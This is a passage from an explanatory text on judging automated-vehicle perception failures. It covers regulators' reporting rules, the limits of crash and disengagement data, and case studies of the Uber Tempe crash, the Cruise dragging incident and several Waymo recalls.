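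Immobilization reports cover driverless cars that stop in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives or retrieves them. The company must report details such as how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Perception can contribute to these stops. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, Waymo cars stopped because traffic signals had gone dark. But in 2023 activists immobilized cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, so the number of immobilizations doesn't show how often perception failed.

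The police will provide evidence that doesn't come from the company. An officer who sees an automated car break a traffic law can now issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, giving the time, place and alleged violation. Officers will see only a few of the failures, and they can't see what the car detected. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that robotaxi companies also have separate obligations to the California Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules don't change.

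### Crash reports to the federal government

Since 2021, NHTSA has collected crash reports nationwide through its Standing General Order. The order requires named manufacturers and operators to report qualifying crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The order's third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025.

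California has written that version into its own rules. Companies must send the DMV the full federal report on any qualifying crash in the state, whether the car was in testing or commercial service. If NHTSA rescinds the order, they must continue to report to California in the June 2025 format. This should protect California's records from a change in federal policy, but not the records of states that rely on NHTSA alone.

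Lin and colleagues summarize several limits that NHTSA acknowledges in the data. Early reports can be incomplete or unverified. Several companies may report the same crash, so counting reports can overstate the number of crashes. Companies also differ in how much they can find out. A robotaxi operator can inspect its own car after a minor collision, while a carmaker may never hear about one involving a customer's car. Tesla's difficulty identifying crashes in its own data shows how such gaps arise.

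The order doesn't require companies to report the mileage needed to turn crash counts into rates. The California State Assembly paper lists 1,352 reported crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Readers can use these counts to see where companies operate, but not to compare how safe their cars are in each state.

Crash reports are also a poor sample of missed detections, because many misses are harmless and many crashes may have other causes. The Assembly paper cites research in which 58% of automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. If another driver rear-ends an automated car, the automated car's detector may have played no part, or it may have caused the crash by making the car brake for something that wasn't there.

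The DMV can ask for evidence that would help distinguish these cases. Under the *Order to Adopt*, it may require images, video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, plots of the distance to objects in the car's path, and camera footage that marks the objects the software was tracking. From this footage, an investigator could see when the software began tracking the pedestrian. The company has to supply this evidence only if the DMV asks, so the standard crash report is much less informative.

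### Comparing companies and finding failures

Lin and colleagues argue that the data in these reports cannot support rankings of companies by disengagements or crashes per mile, even though such rankings are an obvious use of the reports for newspapers and investors. The DMV also says that it does not design the disengagement reports for comparing companies.

Even accurately recorded disengagements may be a poor measure of safety. Comparisons between companies can mislead because companies drive different distances on different roads in different weather. Companies also decide what to log and how to classify it, so one with better records may appear to have more failures.

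An invented example shows how much driving conditions can matter. Company A drives 100,000 miles in quiet suburbs, meets 2,000 pedestrians and has 10 takeovers for pedestrians. Company B drives the same distance in a city centre, meets 100,000 pedestrians and has 50 takeovers. A has one-fifth as many takeovers per mile as B, but ten times as many per pedestrian encountered (one in 200, compared with one in 2,000). Neither California's reports nor the federal ones include the number of pedestrians encountered, so readers can make only the per-mile comparison.

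Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparison first write an "evaluation contract" that states the ability in question, the event that measures it, the number of opportunities for that event, the driving conditions, how the data were collected and the basis for comparison. For the claim that A detects pedestrians at night better than B, the contract would have to include each company's number of night-time encounters, a shared definition of a miss and similar roads. It would also have to include an explanation of how someone looked for misses that led to no takeover.

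Even with better data, the independence of studies is a problem. Lin and colleagues cite as an example a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with estimates for human drivers. Waymo's mileage data and help with the analysis made it possible to calculate crash rates, but Waymo had an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods and, where possible, independent replication.

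The paper contains no new measurements, so it can't show how large these distortions usually are. A small difference between two companies could easily come from their routes or reporting habits. If two companies drove the same streets and one had a hundred times as many crashes per mile, reporting habits alone probably wouldn't explain the difference. But for most claims about detection, Lin and colleagues' objection is decisive because the reports don't count encounters.

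Lin and colleagues accept that the same reports are useful for discovering failures, which doesn't require a rate. Suppose engineers believe that their car always detects a worker holding a stop sign, but a report describes a takeover in which the log shows the car missed one. One confirmed case disproves "always". It doesn't show whether recall is 99.9% or 50%, but the engineers now know to test for this failure.

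Reports from competitors can help in the same way. After reading about the Waymo cars that stopped when San Francisco's traffic signals lost power, engineers at another company could cover the signals on a test track and see what their own car does, even if they don't know whether Waymo's failure rate was high. But if no company has reported trouble with dark signals, engineers should be careful about concluding that the cars handle them well, because the cars may never have encountered any.

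### Counting news stories

Some people form their impression of automated driving from the news instead of official reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the two sources agree. It took 75 incidents involving automated vehicles from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on news coverage, and compared their monthly counts with those of collisions that companies had to report to California.

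The comparison covered January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports in a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Press counts therefore accounted for about 1.5% of the month-to-month variation in reported collisions.

Late reporting does not seem to be the explanation. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. They also used each series to assign every month to a phase, such as rapid growth in incidents. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

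With so few months, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. The paper reports an overlap of 85 months, but its dates span only 74. This discrepancy makes little difference to the interval. A more serious problem is that the two sources cover different events. The press collection includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, which don't belong in the state's test reports. So some of the disagreement comes from this difference in coverage rather than from journalists' choices.

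The result is still a good reason not to treat a run of news stories as a sign that perception is getting worse. Abraham and colleagues learned more by reading the articles. From the events and places described, they could identify when Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had expanded or stopped operating. An engineer can similarly learn from an article that a car failed near a fire scene, but can infer very little from the number of such articles about how often these failures happen.

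### Why companies keep crash data private

Detailed data from one company could help others find the same weakness before it causes harm. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which object detectors' average recall fell to 12.8% on a collection of unusual road scenes. This suggests that detectors trained on ordinary driving could gain a lot from rare examples, although the benchmark score doesn't measure how often a detector would recognize an object it encounters on the road.

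Researchers interviewed twelve employees who work with records of crashes and near-crashes to find out why companies seldom share this data. They conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of incentive, more than a lack of suitable tools. The employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage for their company, not as a public good.

A company's collection of failures also reveals a lot about how its models work and how it improves them. For example, if a company has collected 500 clips of people lying in the road, a competitor could guess that its detector had trouble with them. Finding and labeling the important cases also takes time and money. Sharing these datasets can be politically difficult even between teams at the same company.

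The records most useful for checking engineers' beliefs are therefore among those that companies have the strongest reason to keep private. Twelve interviews can't establish how common each concern is, but Sandhaus and colleagues note that companies rarely share more than regulators require, which is consistent with these concerns. They also note that the required reports often lack the detail needed to understand a crash.

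They suggest several ways to share safety knowledge without exposing a company's software. One is a shared virtual platform of dangerous road situations. A company that had trouble with a person lying behind a parked car could contribute the scene without its sensor data or its detector's output, and competitors could run their own software on it. This would spread knowledge of the triggering condition only if the simulated scene reproduced whatever had made the real one difficult. Universities could also hold the data as intermediaries, or regulators could specify which crash data companies must share.

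### How to read one report

Until companies share more, outsiders have to rely on short descriptions, such as this invented entry: "The car did not slow for a cyclist at dusk in light rain, and the test driver took over. The perception system failed to recognize the cyclist because of glare."

"Failed to recognize" could mean that the detector produced no box for the cyclist, that the confidence threshold removed the box, that the software detected her but classified her as something else, or that it recognized her too late. Only in the first two cases did the system miss her throughout, and the entry doesn't give enough information to tell which of the four happened.

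Next, the reader should separate the report's observations from its inferences. The test driver could see that the car hadn't slowed before the takeover, but not whether it would have braked half a second later. The claim that perception failed must come from the log or from a guess. The claim about glare is a further inference, since the rain or the cyclist's dark clothing might have caused the failure. To support it, the company would need to replay the scene with less glare or compare similar encounters with and without low sun.

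The source of each statement also matters. The company filed the entry, but the description may have come from the test driver, an engineer who examined the log, or a manager who saw neither the event nor the log. A news article that repeats the company's explanation adds no independent evidence. A police officer's notice or another driver's video could confirm that the car didn't slow, but not what its software detected.

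Finally, the reader should list what is missing: the car's speed, its distance from the cyclist, the software version, the time of first detection, and the number of cyclists the car had passed safely in similar light. With the first four, an engineer could work out whether the car detected the cyclist too late to stop. The engineer would need the last to estimate recall.

The entry shows only that a test driver took over near a cyclist at dusk in the rain, and that the company blamed perception. That is enough reason for another company to add cyclists in low sun and rain to its own tests. But the entry doesn't show that the first company's detector is worse, or that the failure surprised its engineers. They may have expected poor detection in glare and told the test driver to watch for it. To know whether they expected it, the reader would need a forecast the engineers wrote before the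 drive, which the old California rule never required.

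## Investigating crashes and recalls

After a serious crash, investigators can often get the car's record of the objects it detected and how it responded to them, which readers of a short report don't have. From this record they can work out where the car went wrong, and sometimes which of its engineers' beliefs was false. Recalls also provide evidence, because a company that recalls automated cars in the United States has to describe the defect to NHTSA. Several recent descriptions concern cars that detected an object and then did the wrong thing.

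### Finding where the failure began

If an automated car hits a woman crossing the road, the failure could have begun in any of five places, and each leaves different evidence in the car's data.

| Where the failure began | What investigators find in the data | Belief that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never sensed | No trace of her in the images, radar or lidar data | "The sensors can see far enough here" |
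| Sensed but not detected | She is in the sensor data but not on the list of objects | "The detector finds people like her" |
| Detected but misclassified | An object in the right place, labelled as a vehicle | "The software recognizes pedestrians" |
| Tracked or predicted wrongly | A pedestrian in the right place, with the wrong speed or path | "The software can tell where she is going" |
| Perceived correctly, answered wrongly | The right object and path, but late braking or none | "The car stops for what it detects" |

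A pedestrian counts as a missed detection only if the car never sensed or never detected them. A test of detection recall can also expose misclassification if it counts only boxes labeled with the right class. But it can't expose a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's movement or a failure to brake, because in both cases the car has detected the pedestrian.

When several things go wrong in one crash, investigators can start with the earliest failure and then ask why the rest of the car didn't compensate for it. If the software labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, for example, the car should still brake, so the wrong label can't fully explain the crash.

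Investigators usually find it harder to establish what the engineers believed than what the car did. They can infer some beliefs from the design. If engineers programmed a car to brake only for objects it had classified, they must have trusted it to classify pedestrians in time, or trusted someone to step in. Investigators can learn of other beliefs only from interviews and internal documents, and people in the same company may hold opposite beliefs.

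### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. A Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car was approaching at about 45 mph, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The following timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

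| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
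| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The radar detected her when the car was about 107 metres away, and the software tracked her until the crash, so this was not a missed detection. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its changing labels made its predictions of her path wrong. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and earlier positions. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her walking steadily across the road. It then treated an unknown object as stationary, and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane.

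Even a correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned the goal of crossing the road only to pedestrians near a crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only if it continuously classified them as a pedestrian and measured their movement. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The software then held back its braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this in an emergency because its engineers were worried about false alarms, and the pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed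 it to sound an alert and slow down gently in that situation, rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact.

The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds before the crash. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The recorded speeds roughly show when the car could still have stopped. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled the woman as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how abruptly it could brake. A correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash, provided the brakes responded almost at once. At 1.2 seconds, the car was only about 22 metres away. Even if it had started braking immediately, it would still have hit her at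 roughly 30 to 35 mph under the same limits.

In the recordings from the car's forward cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Radar and lidar had already detected her by then, but someone who saw only the videos might conclude that the car couldn't have detected her any earlier. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night also found that people could see considerably farther than the video from one of those cameras suggests.

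### What people at Uber knew

The designers of Uber's software left pedestrians crossing between junctions out of its path predictions, but others at the company knew that people crossed there. Safety drivers told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber's training prepared drivers for this. An investigator who asked whether Uber knew about jaywalkers would therefore get a different answer depending on whom they interviewed.

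Road testing hadn't led Uber to correct the omission. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In the preceding 18 months, the fleet had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of those another vehicle had struck the test car. The test car had struck something in only two. In one it hit a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other the safety driver swerved into a parked car. An engineer reading those records would have had little reason to worry about pedestrians.

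By contrast, the one-second pause shows that Uber's engineers knew the software could report emergencies that didn't exist. They relied on the safety driver to deal with the real ones, which assumed that the driver would be watching the road and ready to react within about a second. The car gave no alert when the pause began, so the driver also had to notice the emergency unaided.

That belief was wrong on this drive long before the crash. The driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. Uber had a camera pointing at her, and the NTSB found that the company had the tools to supervise its drivers but did not use them adequately. Watching a random sample of these videos would have been an easy way to test whether safety drivers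 could do what the software's design required of them.

The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also criticized Uber for switching off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving. Uber did this because its radars operated on the same frequencies as Volvo's and could interfere with them, but Uber's replacement was in some respects less capable than Volvo's system.

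### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi also hit her and dragged her 20 feet before it stopped, as Hill reports in *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* (2024). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before she was hit for the first time, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the robotaxi then failed to detect where she was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about its own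 position. As a result, it drove on when it should have made an emergency stop.

The robotaxi detected the woman before it hit her but missed her afterward. A recall test that stopped at the moment of contact would have counted the encounter as a success, because she had been on the list of objects well before the car reached her. Testers have a reason to stop there, since by then the car has already failed to avoid the pedestrian. But Cruise's engineers had programmed the car to respond differently to different collisions, so they also relied on it to identify what it had hit and where the person was. They could have checked this on a closed track with a mannequin lying against or under the car.

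Under a simpler rule, a robotaxi would always stay where it was after touching a pedestrian until a person had checked, so it wouldn't need to locate the victim. It would still have to recognize that it had hit someone, and it would sometimes block traffic unnecessarily after minor contacts. Exponent concluded that a human driver would have done better than the robotaxi, which is plausible because a driver who had just hit someone would probably not pull away without looking.

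The crash is also an example of a company disclosing less than it knew. According to Cruise, California's DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October partly because the company had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. That complaint concerned events the car's data had recorded, not an undiscovered limit of its perception.

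Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Koopman (2024) describes the published file as 109 pages from the law firm, largely about who knew what and who told whom, and 86 redacted pages from Exponent on the technical cause. Outsiders can therefore follow the conversations with regulators more closely than the engineering. Although the law firm's clients were both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover those at General Motors. He also notes, in Cruise's favour, that the company did mention the dragging in a later written report to NHTSA.

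As a result, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Luu, who published a condensed version of the law firm's report, argues that the conduct the firm condemned is normal at technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If he is right, other companies' accounts of what their cars perceived deserve the same caution.

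### Chains and gates

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's robotaxis hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times, without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded to the detection. That description is consistent with almost every row of the sorting table. A chain across a driveway is thin and may return only a few lidar points, so the detector may have missed it. The software may also have detected the chain but treated it as something a car can drive through, like an overhanging twig. More training examples might help the detector find chains, but they wouldn't help if the planner ignored chains that had been detected.

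Waymo wrote in the filing that it had already identified these collisions as an area for improvement, and was preparing software updates, before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. It began releasing the improved software to its fleet on 7 November 2024, and every car had it by 26 December. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025, when all 1,212 affected cars had been running the new software for four months.

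Waymo's engineers therefore knew that their cars sometimes drove into gates, and the company kept the cars in service while it worked on the problem. This could have been reasonable if the collisions were rare and slow, but it was a decision about acceptable risk, not a misunderstanding of the detector. Using the recall date to estimate when the engineers discovered this weakness would also give a date at least a year too late.

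One of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the update. Waymo's filing does not give that car's software version. If the car already had the new software, the collision is evidence about how well the repair worked. Otherwise, it is another example of the old problem.

### Flooded lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph speed limit came to a flooded section that was too deep to drive through. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

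On this description, the car detected the flood but responded wrongly. The word "potentially" makes the case less clear-cut, because cameras and lidar can't easily measure the depth of muddy water. If the software could determine only that the water might be too deep, its perception was incomplete, and the engineers had to decide what the car should do when the depth was uncertain. They seem to have chosen to slow the car down on faster roads. Their mistake was believing that driving slowly into water of unknown depth is safe enough, and better detection of water wouldn't have corrected that belief.

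That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and changes to its maps. By 11 May it had not supplied a final remedy, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The restriction relies on a new assumption, that Waymo can predict where floods are likely and keep its cars away. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. So the April restriction was probably not enough, although it was aimed at faster roads and these streets may have been slower.

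In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to its summary, NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit. A car can detect a child as early as possible and still be going too fast to stop, so early detection wouldn't show that the car was cautious enough.

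### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes Tekedra Mawakana, one of the company's chief executives, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". Pierre Kreitmann, a director of software engineering, said that construction and police activity can differ there.

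The following April and May, Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones on freeways in the Phoenix and San Francisco areas. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that the software repeatedly failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones. The company's recall report lists more than a dozen incursions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's acknowledgment letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo planned to update the software "to detect when the vehicle is in and to avoid entering construction zones".

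This recall involves detection more clearly than the one for floods, but a construction zone is made up of many objects. A car might detect 99% of the cones and still fail to conclude that the lane is closed, or it might recognize the closure but find no way out of the lane. Engineers would therefore need to measure how often the car recognizes a closure early enough to take another route.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May and, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, resumed them in July. On 5 November 2026, three of its robotaxis entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department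 told CBS News that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action.

Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated performance, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

Construction and police activity were the two differences Kreitmann had named a year earlier. He anticipated well where trouble might come from, but he didn't give a rate, a distance, or a result that would have made Waymo delay the launch. The company presumably had more detailed internal targets. If so, comparing them with what happened in April and May would show whether its engineers had underestimated the problem or had expected it and gone ahead.

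### Treating a repair as a new belief

After engineers repair a weakness, they need to test their belief that the car now handles the situation. The easiest test is to replay the original failure. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber reported that the new version correctly classified the woman at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time.

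The engineers had access to this recording for six months, so passing the replay was close to a minimum requirement. Passing doesn't show how often the new version would recognize other people pushing bicycles, or someone pushing a pram or a shopping trolley.

Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it tested the braking and not the detection. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, tested detection as well by driving a standard Volvo of the same model towards a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

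A repair can also do harm. Uber had introduced the one-second pause to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, so removing it risked bringing that braking back. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased, but this is weak evidence about a car travelling at 45 mph in Tempe, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, starting on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

After releasing a repair, a company can count how often the failure recurs. Suppose a fleet has been illegally passing stopped school buses an average of three times a month, and in the first month after a repair it passes none. If the repair had no effect and the events were independent, a month without any would occur about 5% of the time (e^−3). One clean month is therefore fairly good evidence of some improvement, but it doesn't show how much.

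If the company claims to have cut the rate by 90%, to 0.3 a month, it needs ten months without an event to support that claim with 95% confidence. As with miss rates and death rates, the time needed is roughly three divided by the claimed rate. If one event occurs during that time, the total rises to almost 16 months. After only one month, a fleet with a 90% improvement and one with a 70% improvement would often look identical, because neither would have had an event.

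These figures assume that the cars meet as many school buses each month as before, so it is safer to count encounters than months. If the fleet doubles in size and meets twice as many buses, five clean months are enough. If the company keeps its cars away from schools in the afternoon, or if schools are closed for the summer, a clean month may mean very little.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the agency's investigation, describes a Waymo robotaxi that approached such a bus from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 and stopped. The robotaxi then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along its other side. The robotaxi must have detected the bus, because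 it steered around it.

Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. These caused no such trouble until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, in a version released in August and installed widely in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes treated a waiting robotaxi as blocking the bus and moved the car on while the stop arm was still out.

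Here a prediction failure led the cars to respond wrongly, so measuring detection recall for school buses would not have revealed the problem. Waymo's engineers had presumably believed that the new prediction method would not change how the cars behaved around school buses, or had not considered school buses at all. To catch the problem before release, they would have had to retest a behaviour that had been working well.

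Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes in that city alone by 20 November. The counts may differ because not every pass led to a citation. Waymo also counted only citations for this behaviour, so some of the district's cases may have had another cause that the correction didn't address.

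In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance to a level better than human drivers". This claim could be tested by comparing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers on the same streets illegally passed school buses, as a share of the school buses they encountered. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed information about human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the filing contains neither rate.

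Early reports suggested that the correction had not solved the problem. On 24 November, a week after Waymo finished installing it, NHTSA wrote to the company about the 19 cases and asked whether it had developed or implemented a fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told NHTSA that five incidents had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of these may have involved the old version, because the update took 12 days to reach every car. By 1 December, however, the district had recorded a twentieth citation, which it said came after the fix (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request to stop operating during the hours when children get on and off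 buses.

A case from January 2026 shows that a repair can work as designed without ending the problem. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB had not yet determined the cause when it published its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

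The car had detected the bus and waited. It then passed because a person gave it a wrong answer, not because the software judged that the car was blocking the bus, so the November correction was probably irrelevant. Waymo's engineers could have fixed the prediction problem, as they believed, and still have been wrong to expect their cars to stop for school buses. Because the cars rely on remote workers, engineers' beliefs about how often those workers answer correctly from the images they receive also need testing. Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so doing better than human drivers around school buses may not be a very demanding standard.

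In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had solved the problem. The agency did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

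NHTSA's statement is compatible with a large improvement. If there were 12 incidents in the two months before the repair and 15 in the twelve months after it, most would have happened after the repair, even though the monthly rate had fallen by about 80%, from 6 to 1.25. But the later incidents show that the repair didn't eliminate the behaviour, and traffic law requires drivers to stop every time. NHTSA also wants to know what caused those incidents, and the totals don't show that.

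The arithmetic used for the invented fleet also gives a rough check of Waymo's reply. Before and just after the repair, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses in Austin about 1.5 times a week, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. To support a 90% cut, to 0.15 a week, Waymo would need about 20 school weeks without an incident. There were about that many between the end of March and early November, excluding the summer holidays. A 90% cut in Austin is plausible if Waymo's cars met as many school buses as before and if citations are a good count of illegal passes. An illegal pass leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it and somebody follows it up, so Waymo's statement may not cover every pass. Even a perfect record since March would be evidence about the software and remote workers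 of that period, which may differ from the repair that Waymo finished installing in November 2025.
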